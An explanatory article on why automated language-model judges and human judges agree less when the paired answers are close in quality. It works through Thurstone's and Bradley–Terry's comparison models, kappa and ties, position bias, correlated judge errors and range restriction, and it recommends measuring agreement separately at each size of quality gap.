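# Why automated and human judges disagree more as the outputs being compared improve

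## Comparing two answers as a discrimination task

Pairwise judging is a way of evaluating language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Two models answer the same prompt, and a judge decides which answer is better. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins against another model, and win rates among many models give a ranking. The judge can be a person or an automated judge, which is a language model given the prompt, both answers and an instruction to choose between them. Automated judges cost far less than people, so developers use them to rank models, to choose between versions of a model, and to produce training data.

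The case for trusting automated judges rests mostly on their agreement with people. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was an early large test of that agreement. Six models answered 80 two-part questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on the answers. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with a human judge on 85% of verdicts, while two human judges agreed with each other on 81%. The 85% is an average, and GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from 70% when two models had similar win rates to nearly 100% when one was far ahead.

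That spread matters more now that most systems worth comparing are good. If their answers are often close in quality, agreement will fall. A model of comparison that is almost a century old predicts this fall even when the judges have not changed, so lower agreement doesn't necessarily mean that something is wrong with the automated judge. The model also shows when better answers should make no difference to agreement.

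### Agreement, ties and kappa

Agreement is the share of pairs on which two judges give the same verdict. It depends heavily on how ties are treated. Two judges who choose at random agree half the time if they must pick one of the two answers, and a third of the time if they can also call a tie.

Zheng and colleagues calculated agreement with and without ties, using the same judges and answers. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, once in each order, and its verdict was counted as a tie if it changed with the order. When ties counted as a separate verdict, GPT-4 and a human judge agreed on 66% of 1,343 votes. When all ties were excluded, they agreed on 85% of the remaining 859.

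Kappa is agreement after a correction for chance. The guide *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, written for medical researchers, gives the general form:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. With random choice as the baseline, the 66% above becomes a kappa of 0.49 and the 85% becomes 0.70. The tie rule still affects the result after this correction, because dropping ties also drops many of the pairs that are hardest to call.

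Chance agreement can be defined in more than one way. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure, calculates it from how often each judge picks each answer. If one judge picks the first answer 70% of the time and the other 60% of the time, they would agree by chance on 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of pairs. This discounts a shared habit of picking the first answer, provided the analyst records verdicts as "first" and "second" rather than by system name. A fair-coin baseline sets chance agreement at 50%, so it doesn't discount that habit. Neither method corrects for how hard the pairs are.

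### The perception model

Suppose each answer has some underlying quality. The quality gap is the first answer's quality minus the second's, so it is positive when the first is better. A close pair has a small gap in either direction, and a far pair has a large one.

A judge has no direct access to the gap. What the judge has is a reading of it, made of three parts: the gap itself, a bias, and random noise. If the reading is above zero, the judge picks the first answer. Bias is a consistent pull on verdicts from something other than quality, such as the order of the answers or their length. Noise is variation with no consistent direction. If the noise follows a bell curve, then

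P(first) = Φ((gap + bias) / noise)

where "noise" stands for the standard deviation of the random part. The symbol Φ denotes the cumulative normal distribution: Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its centre. Half the curve lies below the centre, so Φ(0) is 0.5. Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(2) about 0.98. An unbiased judge facing a gap as large as its own noise therefore picks the better answer 84% of the time.

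This probability, plotted against the gap, forms an S-shaped discrimination curve, which psychologists call a psychometric function. The steepness of the curve reflects the judge's sensitivity, which is how strongly the judge's choices follow the gap, apart from any bias. Halving the noise doubles the sensitivity. Bias shifts the curve sideways without changing its steepness.

The core of this is the work of the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, published in 1927. He started from the fact that an observer who compares the same two weights or handwriting specimens on different occasions does not always give the same verdict. Thurstone concluded that the impression a specimen makes fluctuates around a most common value. His law recovers the distance between two specimens from the proportion of judgments that favour one of them:

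S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the two scale values, σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads of the two impressions, and x₁₂ is the number of standard deviations that matches the observed proportion (1 for a proportion of 84%). The square root is the "noise" in the formula for P(first), and r is the correlation between the two impressions within a single judgment. A reader in a generous mood thinks better of both specimens, which makes r positive, and much of the shared generosity cancels in the comparison. Contrast pushes r in the negative direction, because one fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse. In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, the spreads are equal and r is zero, so the noise is 1.414 times the spread of a single impression. Thurstone had no separate term for bias.

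Most rankings of language models use a close relative, the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who presented it in 1952. It replaces the bell curve with the logistic function:

P(first) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ₁ − θ₂))

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the strengths of the two contestants. The Elo ratings of chess are the same model on another scale. If one multiplies the gap in noise units by about 1.7 before applying the logistic function, the two curves stay within one percentage point of each other everywhere, and the choice between them rarely matters. The logistic version does make one property easy to see. As Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, point out, the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts differ by exactly the size of the gap. A wrong verdict on a far pair is strong evidence that something is amiss with a judge. On a pair with almost no gap, either verdict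 is about as likely as the other and reveals next to nothing.

An automated judge can be noisy even when its verdicts are repeatable. With randomness in its output turned off, a language model may return the same verdict every time it sees the same pair in the same order. It can still react to quirks of wording that favour the better answer in one pair and the worse answer in the next. Across many pairs those reactions have no consistent direction, so they count as noise in the discrimination model.

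*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) measured sensitivity and bias in three small language models that answered factual questions and had to distinguish their own right answers from their wrong ones. Mistral-7B had higher sensitivity than Llama-3-8B (1.97 against 1.39), but Llama did better on a standard calibration score. Raising the temperature, which controls randomness, changed sensitivity and bias together. The two are mathematically separate, but a change of settings may alter both, and estimating them for a pairwise judge requires its own method.

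### Agreement between two judges

Let p be the probability that one judge picks the better answer of a pair, and q the same probability for another judge. They agree if both pick the better answer or both pick the worse one. If their noise is independent,

agreement = p·q + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The first four columns of the table follow from Φ and this formula, assuming two unbiased judges with equal noise and no ties. The kappa values also require that the better answer comes first half the time. The later discussion of bias uses the last column.

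| Gap, in units of noise | Each judge picks the better answer | Agreement | Kappa | Verdicts that change on swapping, for a judge with a first-position bias of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7% | 95.6% | 0.91 | 7% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 73.3% | 0.47 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 57.3% | 0.15 | 50% |
| 0 | (no better answer) | 50.0% | 0 | 57% |

Each judge's skill and noise are the same in every row. Their agreement falls from 96% to 57% only because the gap between the two answers shrinks to a quarter of its former size.

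The formula can also be written as ½ + ½(2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is symmetric in p and q. If agreement falls because one judge has become noisier, the agreement rate alone therefore can't show which judge it was, and careless human votes can be mistaken for errors by the automated judge.

Noise in the human votes also limits agreement. At a gap of 1, a flawless automated judge would agree with a human judge of the kind in the table on only 84% of pairs, and a second such human judge would agree on 73%. GPT-4's agreement with people was 85%, compared with 81% between people. This could be because GPT-4's judgments are less noisy than a single person's, although the two percentages also come from different sets of votes once ties are excluded.

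Pooling people's labels widens the difference, because combining votes averages out noise. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) points out that researchers often score an automated judge against the combined label of several people while scoring each person against other individuals. At a gap of 1, any judge from the table would agree with one other judge on 73% of pairs, and with the majority of three such judges on 80%.

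In this model, the judge calls a tie when the reading falls within a band around zero. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a logistic model with cutoffs of this kind. Its score for the automated judge is a multiple of the score that reflects human preference, plus terms for features such as length. The multiple corresponds to sensitivity and the added terms to bias.

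How ties are handled can change the agreement rate considerably. If both judges call a tie whenever the difference they perceive is within half a noise unit of zero, and the gap is 1, they agree on 54% of pairs when ties count as a third verdict. They agree on 84% when every pair that either judge called a tie is dropped. With ties forbidden, the figure was 73%. Anyone comparing agreement across two studies, or across two years of the same study, has to first check how ties were handled.

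A judge's instructions can change the band of quality differences that it calls a tie. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) wrote answers to ten tasks, each with a checklist of five requirements, and defined the gap between two answers as the number of extra requirements that one of them met. When both answers met the same requirements, the open model Qwen2.5-32B declared a winner in 26% of calls with an ordinary prompt and in none with a stricter one. When one answer met one extra requirement, the stricter prompt reduced the rate at which the model picked the better answer from 94% to 50%, because the model called ties instead. A wider band would explain both changes, but the experiment was too small to rule out that the model also became less sensitive to differences.

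### A fixed bias and a closing gap

A judge may also favour whichever answer comes first. With a bias of 0.5 noise units and a gap of 2, it picks the better answer with probability Φ(2.5), or 99.4%, when that answer comes first, and Φ(1.5), or 93.3%, when it comes second. If the noise is independent each time, swapping the order changes the winner on about 7% of pairs at a gap of 2 and about 57% at a gap of 0.

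The bias doesn't cause all of those changes. An unbiased judge with the same noise would also reverse its verdict on 4% of pairs at a gap of 2 and on 50% at a gap of 0. Order consistency, the share of pairs on which the verdict survives the swap, therefore falls as the gap closes even for a judge with no preference for either position. The effect of the bias alone is the share of verdicts that would come out differently without it, with the noise held fixed. That share is 3% at a gap of 2 and 19% at a gap of 0. It is smaller at a gap of 2 because a large gap usually outweighs the bias, which is the same size in both cases.

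Usami and colleagues showed three automated judges 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements. In an extreme case, Llama-3.1-8B picked the same position in both orders for 58 of the 60 pairs, so the winner depended almost entirely on the order. It picked the better answer in 61% of calls when that answer met one more requirement than the other, and in every call when it met five more. All three judges always called a tie when given two identical, non-empty texts. But identical texts are easy to recognise, so a judge that passes this test may still choose by position when two different answers are equally good.

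Such a bias lowers agreement with people only slightly if the order is random. A judge with a bias of 0.5 agrees with an unbiased judge on 94.2% of pairs at a gap of 2, compared with 95.6% for two unbiased judges. At a gap of 1, the figures are 71.3% and 73.3%. At a gap of 0, both are 50%, which is chance. But if one system's answers always come first, the errors no longer cancel, and the biased judge would give that system a 69% win rate over an equally good rival.

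### Better answers and closer answers

The formula depends only on the gap between the two answers. Agreement therefore stays the same if both systems improve equally, and should rise if only the stronger one improves. Improvement lowers agreement through this mechanism only when it narrows the gap, either because the weaker system catches up or because both approach the best answer the prompt allows. Brocai and Becker note that prompts that draw uniformly weak answers narrow the gap just as those that draw uniformly strong ones do. For example, two systems that both fail a hard proof can be as difficult to separate as two that both complete an easy one.

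The convergence has to happen within pairs, because two systems can have the same average quality while one is much better at code and the other at prose. Suppose the gap is 2 in the first system's favour on half the prompts and 2 in the second's favour on the rest. The win rate is 50%, yet two judges from the table would agree on 96% of pairs. So a win rate near 50% does not reliably show that the answers in each pair are close in quality.

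The same average agreement can also come from different mixes of gaps. A test set with half its pairs at a gap of 2 and half at 0 gives about 73%, the same as a set in which every gap is 1. If the share of pairs at a gap of 2 in the first set then drops to a fifth, agreement falls to 59%, even though agreement at each gap hasn't changed. Distinguishing a change in the mix of gaps from a change in the judge requires measuring agreement at each gap size.

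Better answers could also lower agreement by being noisier to judge, even if the gap in quality between them stays the same. Agreement depends on the size of that gap relative to the noise, as Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* illustrates with three imagined specimens, A, B and C. The distance from B to C is 1.5 times the distance from A to B, but the spread of impressions also grows by half from each specimen to the next. As a result, 71% of judgments put B above A and 71% put C above B, even though B and C are further apart. Better answers may be noisier to judge if they are also longer or more technical, but this would need to be tested by experiment.

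### Rival explanations

Falling agreement has four main explanations other than a shrinking gap, and more than one may apply at once.

Human judges may have become noisier because they are tired, hurried, or unable to check the answers. Doubling the noise of one judge in the table lowers agreement from 96% to 83% at the original gap of 2, and from 73% to 63% at a gap of 1. Agreement does not change at a gap of 0.

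The automated judge may have become less sensitive, perhaps because the answers are now too good for it to evaluate. The formula is symmetric between the two judges, so this produces exactly the same agreement rates as noisier human judgments would. Only outside evidence, such as how well people agree with each other, can distinguish the two causes. Unlike a shrinking quality gap between answers, both also lower agreement on pairs that are far apart in quality.

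Biases may be deciding more of the verdicts, either because the differences in quality between answers have shrunk while the biases stayed the same, or because the biases have grown. Order bias is the easiest to test, since one can swap the answers. Length, style and authorship are harder to vary without changing the quality.

The last possibility is that the judges value different things, so there is no single gap in quality for both to perceive. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared an automated judge with two human panels, three experts and five crowdworkers, who had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. The judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers were not answering at random, since one crowdworker's ratings predicted the average of the others' with a correlation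 of about 0.62. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the automated judge did. Using a judge 64 times larger raised the correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but left the correlation with the crowdworkers near zero. The panels followed different procedures (the experts saw one another's first-round scores), so the cause of the split is unknown.

These are correlations between scores, but the same lesson applies to pairs. If the gap one judge perceives between two answers is unrelated to the gap the other perceives, they will agree on half the pairs, however consistent each judge is and however large the gaps look to either. Thurstone saw this danger when he extended his law from one observer to a group, a step he thought safe only "if the group is not split in some curious way with prejudices". Improvement might widen such a split, because once both answers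 are correct, judges can choose between them only on tone, length and emphasis, and people differ on those.

### Independence and shared tastes

The agreement formula multiplies p by q, which assumes that the judges err independently. That is, once the pair and its order are fixed, knowing that one judge has erred doesn't change the probability that the other has. This assumption fails when the judges share tastes.

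If the taste can be identified, it can be included in the bias term. For example, if two answers are equally good but one is longer, and both judges have a bias of 0.5 noise units towards length, they will agree on 57% of such pairs rather than the 50% expected by chance. If one judge favours the longer answer and the other favours the shorter one by the same amount, agreement drops to 43%. Independent noise can't bring agreement below 50%, so a figure reliably below that, with ties excluded, means that something is pulling the two judges in opposite directions.

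Tastes that nobody has identified stay in the noise and make the judges' errors correlate. If c is the correlation between their errors (0 for independent judges, 1 for equally accurate judges who always err together), agreement becomes

p·q + (1 − p)(1 − q) + 2c √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Among automated judges, c is often well above zero. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges on 1,133 pairs with trusted labels, using five small open models with two prompts each. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21. By the usual statistical correction, the ten judges together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right on 91–93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would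 be.

Some correlation is expected in any mixed set because close pairs are hard for everyone, but that does not seem to explain much of it here. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult the open models had found each pair, the correlation among six leading models hardly changed on one dataset (0.465 to 0.467) and fell only from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a labelling task, which did not involve comparing pairs of answers. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

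The extra term affects close pairs most. With c at 0.56, two judges from the table would agree on 98% of pairs at a gap of 2, 88% at a gap of 1, and 78% at a gap of 0, where independent judges would agree on only 50%. Two automated judges can therefore keep agreeing with each other after their agreement with people has fallen to chance, so a second automated judge that agrees with the first on a close pair adds little evidence that either is right.

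## Measuring agreement at each size of quality gap

An analyst can sort the pairs of outputs into bins by quality gap and measure agreement within each bin to distinguish a change in the judges from a change in the pairs. Brocai and Becker recommend assessing automated judges this way.

### Estimating the gap

Each pair's gap has to be estimated from evidence that isn't used to score the judge. The best evidence is an outside measurement, such as a laboratory value or the number of requirements an answer meets. Human votes are the usual alternative. If 84% of people prefer the first answer, the gap is about one unit of human noise, because Φ(1) is 0.84.

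Measuring the quality gap between two answers directly takes many votes on the same pair, and most datasets have only a few. Analysts therefore often use the gap between the two systems that wrote the answers. *OSCAR* (2026) scores each of the six systems by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to 1,689 of the human votes that Zheng and colleagues collected, counting a tie as half a win for each side. It doesn't use the automated judge's verdicts to compute the scores. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) more simply measures how far the human win rate is from 50%. Both measures assign the same gap to every prompt given to the same two systems, so some pairs of answers that differ widely in quality end up in the bin for the smallest gaps.

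Using the same votes to set the gap and to score the judge creates a false pattern. Suppose three people vote on each pair, every pair has a gap of 1, and an automated judge always picks the better answer. An analyst treats unanimous pairs as far apart in quality and 2–1 splits as close, then compares the judge with the majority. The judge agrees with the majority on 99% of the unanimous pairs but only 84% of the splits, because a 2–1 majority is wrong more often. The judge agrees with a fourth person, whose vote wasn't used to sort the pairs, 84% of the time in both groups. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* also sorts items by human consensus, but it compares the judge with individual people within each group, so the judge and the people are both scored against the same unreliable labels.

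### What to report for each bin

The number of pairs in each bin should be reported because the margin of error depends on it. An agreement rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points with 100 pairs and 5 points with 400. The discrimination model predicts 57% agreement at a gap of 0.5 and 50% at a gap of 0, so distinguishing the two requires at least 200 pairs in the bin. Agreement tends to be correlated across pairs that share a prompt or a system, which makes the true margins wider.

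For each bin, an analyst should also report each judge's share of ties and the agreement with and without ties, because dropping ties removes data mainly from the bins of close pairs. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that in one large set of votes on pairs of chatbot answers, 18.7% were ties and another 17.0% were "both are bad". Keeping only votes for a winner discards about 36% of that data. A "both are bad" vote is not quite a tie, since two bad answers can still differ in quality.

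Dropping ties raised agreement in *MindTailor* (2026) almost as much as it did for Zheng and colleagues. Three automated judges compared replies to people seeking emotional support. Any two judges agreed on 66–76% of comparisons when a tie counted as a third verdict, and on 82–91% when comparisons that either judge called a tie were excluded. A judge can raise the second figure by calling more ties on the comparisons it finds hardest.

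Kappa helps show whether a judge distinguishes between answers or only between systems. Suppose people prefer system A to system B on 95% of prompts, and an automated judge also picks A on 95% of prompts, but chooses which ones at random. The two agree on 90.5% of pairs. If the analyst records verdicts by system name, chance agreement is also 90.5% and kappa is 0. If the analyst records them as "first" and "second", with the order random, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.81. The second kappa is higher only because the judge usually picks the stronger system.

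### Comparing the bins with the predicted curve

When gaps are measured in units of human noise, the agreement formula can be used to predict the agreement rate in each bin. The analyst adjusts one number, the automated judge's noise, until the predictions match the measured rates as closely as possible. A good fit suggests that the size of the quality gap and ordinary noise explain the disagreement.

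Agreement that levels off at, say, 85% on pairs with large quality gaps points to errors that persist however large the gap is, such as careless votes or a judge that misreads some prompts. Agreement well above 50% at a gap of zero suggests that the judges share tastes, or that errors in the estimated gaps have put pairs with large gaps in the bin for the smallest ones.

### Agreement by gap in language-model judges

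Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap between two systems widened, measuring the gap as the difference in win rate. They compared six systems, which make 15 pairings, and counted only non-tied votes when calculating agreement for each pairing. Even with both rounds of questions pooled, each pairing has about 115 such votes, so the 70% figure has a margin of error of about 8 points.

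The low end of that range is well above chance, as expected if evenly matched systems still differ on individual prompts. If the quality gaps on individual prompts follow a bell curve centred on zero, and GPT-4 and the human judges are equally noisy, 70% agreement implies that the gaps have a standard deviation of about 1.2 noise units. At the high end, some of the agreement probably comes from lopsided win rates, as in the example of systems A and B.

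*BlenderWorld* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three much newer models as judges of 3D scenes built by AI agents in the modelling program Blender. Each automated judge scored two scenes made from the same request on a scale of 0 to 100, and its preference was the scene it scored higher. Three people also compared the scenes, and their majority verdict, which could be a tie, served as the label. Three pairs had no majority, which left 147. In 70 of these, the two scenes' average scores across the three automated judges differed by less than 10 points.

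| Automated judge | All 147 pairs | 70 close pairs | Other 77 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-terra | 83% | 69% | 96% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 78% | 59% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 77% | 56% | 96% |

On the far pairs, the three judges matched the human label about equally often, 73 or 74 times out of 77. GPT-5.6-terra leads in the last column only because of the close pairs, where it matched the human label 48 times, compared with 41 and 39 for the others. With 70 close pairs, each of those rates has a margin of error of 11 or 12 percentage points.

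Ties probably account for part of the fall. A judge is unlikely to give two outputs exactly the same overall score, so a pair that people called a tie almost always counted as a disagreement. If people called a fifth of the close pairs ties, a judge that never gave equal scores could agree with them on at most 80% of close pairs, and guessing would score 40%. DeepSeek's 56% would then mean that it picked the output people preferred in 70% of the close pairs where they had a preference. When Fang and colleagues used only scores from a yes-or-no checklist, agreement on close pairs was just 33–51%, perhaps because many scenes passed the same checks and tied.

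Human noise might also explain some of the fall in these two studies. It can't explain the results in *Scientific Discovery Under Validation Congestion via Multi-Fidelity Pairwise Rankings* (Wijaya, Lo and colleagues, 2026), which checked Claude Opus 5.5's judgments against measured values. Claude judged which of two candidate molecules had the higher value of a property such as solubility. The gap was the difference between the two measured values, divided by the standard deviation of the dataset. Across three datasets, with three runs on each, Claude was near chance on the pairs with the smallest gaps and right about 65% of the time on those with the largest.

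The rise is in the expected direction, but it reaches only 65%. Since Φ(0.39) is 0.65, even the widest gaps were only about 0.4 standard deviations of Claude's noise, so its sensitivity on this task was poor at every gap. The pairs were also unusually hard, because the system asked Claude mainly about pairs that cheaper methods had left uncertain. A pair with a wide gap was therefore often one whose gap those methods had failed to recognise as wide. Claude might do better on randomly chosen pairs with the same gaps.

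### The same fall in older metrics

Researchers saw this pattern before language models became judges. They had long scored translations and summaries with automatic metrics, many of which measure how closely a text matches one written by a person. BLEU, for translation, and ROUGE, for summaries, count the words and phrases that the two texts share.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, surveyed recent papers and found that a new summarization system typically beat earlier ones by about 0.5 ROUGE points. They then tested whether differences that small matched human judgments. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which, without ties, is the share of system pairs that the metric and people rank the same way minus the share they rank differently. A τ of 0 means they agree on half the pairs.

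Across all pairs of systems in two datasets, ROUGE had a τ of 0.45 and 0.73, which corresponds to agreement with human judges on about 73% and 87% of pairs. For pairs within 0.5 ROUGE points of each other, τ fell to 0.08 and 0.0, or agreement of 54% and 50%. The τ for BERTScore, a newer metric that compares meaning as well as wording, fell from 0.77 to 0.42 on the closest fifth of pairs in the first dataset. That dataset had 16 systems, or 120 pairs, and only about 24 of those pairs were within 0.5 ROUGE points. The margin of error around the 54% is therefore about 20 points, and Deutsch and colleagues warn against firm conclusions.

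*Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020) ranked summarization systems by human score, then measured how well metrics correlated with those scores as the comparison narrowed to fewer of the top systems. In a dataset from 2008, and in a new one that mixed two types of summarizer, the correlations shrank and some turned negative. But among new systems that copy sentences from the article, several metrics correlated better as the group narrowed, and among those that write their own sentences, one version of ROUGE stayed highly correlated throughout. There were too few systems for significance tests.

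Keeping only the best systems raises the average quality, but also narrows the range of quality and shrinks the sample. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, tried to separate these effects using the 2019 results of an annual translation competition. The organisers had found that in 7 of 18 language pairs, the correlation between metrics and human scores fell towards zero or below as they cut the list to the best four systems. If high quality were the cause, the fall should appear in the four language pairs whose best systems were close to human quality. It appeared in two of them, but the correlation held steady in the third and rose in the fourth. The correlation also fell for English–Kazakh, where even the best systems were far below human quality.

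Mathur and colleagues then calculated correlations for successive groups of four or eight systems, moving up the ranking from worst to best. The correlations varied widely but showed no consistent trend with quality. In German–English, BLEU correlated perfectly with the human scores for the systems ranked second to fifth, but its correlation for the top four was −1. They concluded that similar quality and small samples explained much of the fall in correlation, and that there was too little data to tell whether high quality had an effect of its own.

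They also compared BLEU scores with human judgments across 1,362 pairs of systems. When the BLEU difference was statistically significant but less than 3 points, human judges found no significant difference in more than half of the pairs. When it was 3 to 5 points, human judges found no significant difference in about a quarter.

A similar result for chatbots is harder to interpret. *How to Choose How to Choose Your Chatbot* (Khayrallah, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) scored outputs from more than 1,750 systems and found that metrics correlated less with one another among the top systems than among all of them. The study included no human judgments. It also counted a system as "top" if it was in the top 1% on any metric, which itself weakens the correlations by admitting systems that excel on one metric and do poorly on the rest.

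### Range restriction

Statisticians call the general effect range restriction. The correlation between a judge's scores and true quality depends on how much quality varies, so it falls when the answers become more alike, even if the judge has not changed. If the relationship is linear and the judge's noise stays the same, the new correlation is

r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

where r is the correlation in the full set and u is the standard deviation of quality in the narrower set divided by that in the full set.

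Suppose r is 0.80. Quality then accounts for 64% of the variance in the judge's scores (0.80 squared) and noise for the other 36%. If the spread of quality shrinks to 40% of what it was, the variance due to quality falls from 0.64 to 0.64 × 0.4², or about 0.10, while the noise stays at 0.36. The correlation becomes √(0.10 / 0.46), or about 0.47.

The same narrowing of quality lowers pairwise accuracy. If quality and noise both follow bell curves, the judge picks the better of two random answers with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality and the arcsine is in radians. Accuracy is 80% at a correlation of 0.80 and 66% at 0.47. The correlation falls further when human scores are used in place of true quality, because they are noisy too. If two equally noisy sets of scores start with a correlation of 0.80, the same narrowing reduces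 it to 0.39.

The formula can also show when a correlation falls too far for range restriction alone to explain. In the English–German results, Mathur and colleagues removed two of the 22 systems because their human scores were far from the rest. BLEU's correlation with human scores fell from 0.97 to 0.81, which range restriction would explain if the spread of quality had shrunk to about 35% of its original size. The same shrinkage should have reduced the correlation of YiSi-2, a metric that needs no human translation, from 0.92 to about 0.63, but it fell to −0.01. The estimate is rough with only 20 systems left, but it suggests that YiSi-2 could separate the outliers from the other systems but could hardly rank the rest.

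A wider range has the opposite effect. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares people with automated judges on 300 samples of model behaviour, chosen to cover low, middle and high judge scores. The correlation for one trait, guardedness, was 0.78 on those samples, but 0.63 when the judges' scores covered all 2,500. The wider range of scores in the 300 samples may partly explain the difference, though most of the judges' scores in the second comparison were also for samples that people had not rated. A judge validated on deliberately varied examples may therefore seem to get worse when used on a narrower set.

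### Bins built from the judge's own scores

Fang et al. and Deutsch et al. both defined close pairs by the scores of the judges or metrics under test. A pair with a large quality gap therefore counts as close whenever the judge or metric gives both outputs similar scores. Low agreement on close pairs may reflect pairs that are hard to judge, mistakes by the judge or metric, or both.

Suppose that half the pairs have a true gap of 2 and half have a gap of 0, and that an automated judge and a human judge each read the gap with noise of standard deviation 1. The two judges agree on 96% of the pairs with a gap of 2 and 50% of the pairs with a gap of 0. If an analyst instead labels a pair "close" when the automated judge's reading is within 1 of zero, and "far" otherwise, about 19% of the "close" pairs have a true gap of 2. The automated judge underestimated the gap in these pairs, so it picks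 the better answer in only 86% of them, compared with 98% of all pairs with a gap of 2. Agreement is then 57% for "close" pairs and 85% for "far" pairs, so the gap appears to affect agreement less than it does.

A judge's scores can fail to show a quality gap. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers one at a time. On 3,662 of 7,000 pairs, it gave both answers the same score even though the outside scorer used as the standard preferred one. Grouping pairs by GPT-5's scores would have put all of these at a gap of zero. When GPT-5 compared the two answers directly, it picked a winner on 97.9% of the pairs and was right on 78.5%. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% on pairs with the smallest gaps in the outside scorer's ratings to 94.1% on pairs with the largest.

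*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) sorted pairs of persuasive arguments into three bins by quality gap, using an automated judge's earlier verdicts. The judge's advantage probability, a score that compares it with individual human annotators, stayed between 0.82 and 0.86 across the bins. The gap may still have mattered, because people were more consistent on the pairs with the widest gap, which raised the standard for the judge. The judge's choices also correlated more strongly with human preferences on those pairs (0.66) than overall (0.49).

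Sorting pairs into bins by the metric's own scores does suit a different purpose. A researcher whose new system gains 0.5 ROUGE points has only the metric's score to go on and wants to know how often people would see an improvement, which is the question Deutsch and colleagues asked.

### A change in the mix of pairs

In *BlenderWorld*, 48% of the pairs were close. If a later test set had 80% close pairs and each judge's agreement within each bin stayed the same, overall agreement would fall from 83% to 74% for GPT-5.6-terra and from 77% to 64% for DeepSeek.

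An analyst can estimate how much of an actual fall in agreement comes from a changed mix of close and far pairs by applying the old mix to the new agreement rates. Suppose GPT-5.6-terra's overall agreement drops from 83% to 70% on a new set with 80% close pairs, and its agreement rates there are 65% on close pairs and 90% on far ones. With the old mix, those rates would give 78% overall. So about 5 points of the fall come from lower agreement within the bins, and 8 come from the larger share of close pairs. Applying the new mix to the old rates instead attributes 4 points to lower agreement and 9 to the mix, so the split is approximate.

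This works only if a gap of a given size represents the same difference in quality in both sets. Bradley–Terry scores show only differences among the systems in one set, so the two sets need some systems in common. Gaps estimated from votes also shrink when voters become noisier. If human noise doubles, the share of people who prefer the better answer in a pair with a gap of 1 falls from 84% to 69%, and the estimated gap falls to 0.5, even though neither answer has changed. To detect this, the analyst can have current voters judge some of the old pairs again. If the estimated gaps for those pairs have shrunk, the voters have changed.

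## Measuring how far human judges agree on the same pairs

An automated judge's rate of agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other on the same pairs. If an automated judge agrees with people on 58% of close pairs, it is doing badly if two people agree on 90% of those pairs, but it may be as accurate as they are if they also agree on only 58%.

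Comparing how often people agree with each other and how often an automated judge agrees with them requires using the same pairs, because agreement depends on the quality gap between the outputs. Ties also have to be counted the same way. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, the automated judge, GPT-5.4, matched the human choice in 72.4% of the 2,990 votes that expressed a preference. People agreed with each other 59.1% of the time on the 154 pairs that more than one person judged. Those pairs may have been harder than the rest, and *ReFigBench* doesn't specify whether the 59.1% counts ties. If it does, the comparable figure for GPT-5.4 is between 51% and 53%, which is lower than the human figure.

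### Collecting the votes

Two votes per pair are enough to estimate how often people agree. With three or more, an analyst can also find careless voters by comparing each person with the rest of the panel.

People must vote without seeing each other's verdicts. Narayanan used experts' ratings of news summaries, and seeing one another's first-round scores raised the experts' agreement from 0.41 to 0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha is a relative of kappa that handles rating scales and any number of raters. The crowdworkers, who rated the summaries once and anonymously, scored 0.49, which was higher than the experts' first-round agreement.

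Voters should not see the automated judge's verdict, because a vote changed in response to it is no longer independent of the judge. When people disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them GPT-4's judgment. People called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%.

An analyst should measure the automated judge and each person against the same target. One way is to hold out one person at a time, combine the remaining votes, and compare both the judge's vote and the held-out person's vote with the combined vote. With few voters, it is simpler to leave the votes uncombined and compare the judge's average agreement with one person to the average agreement between two people.

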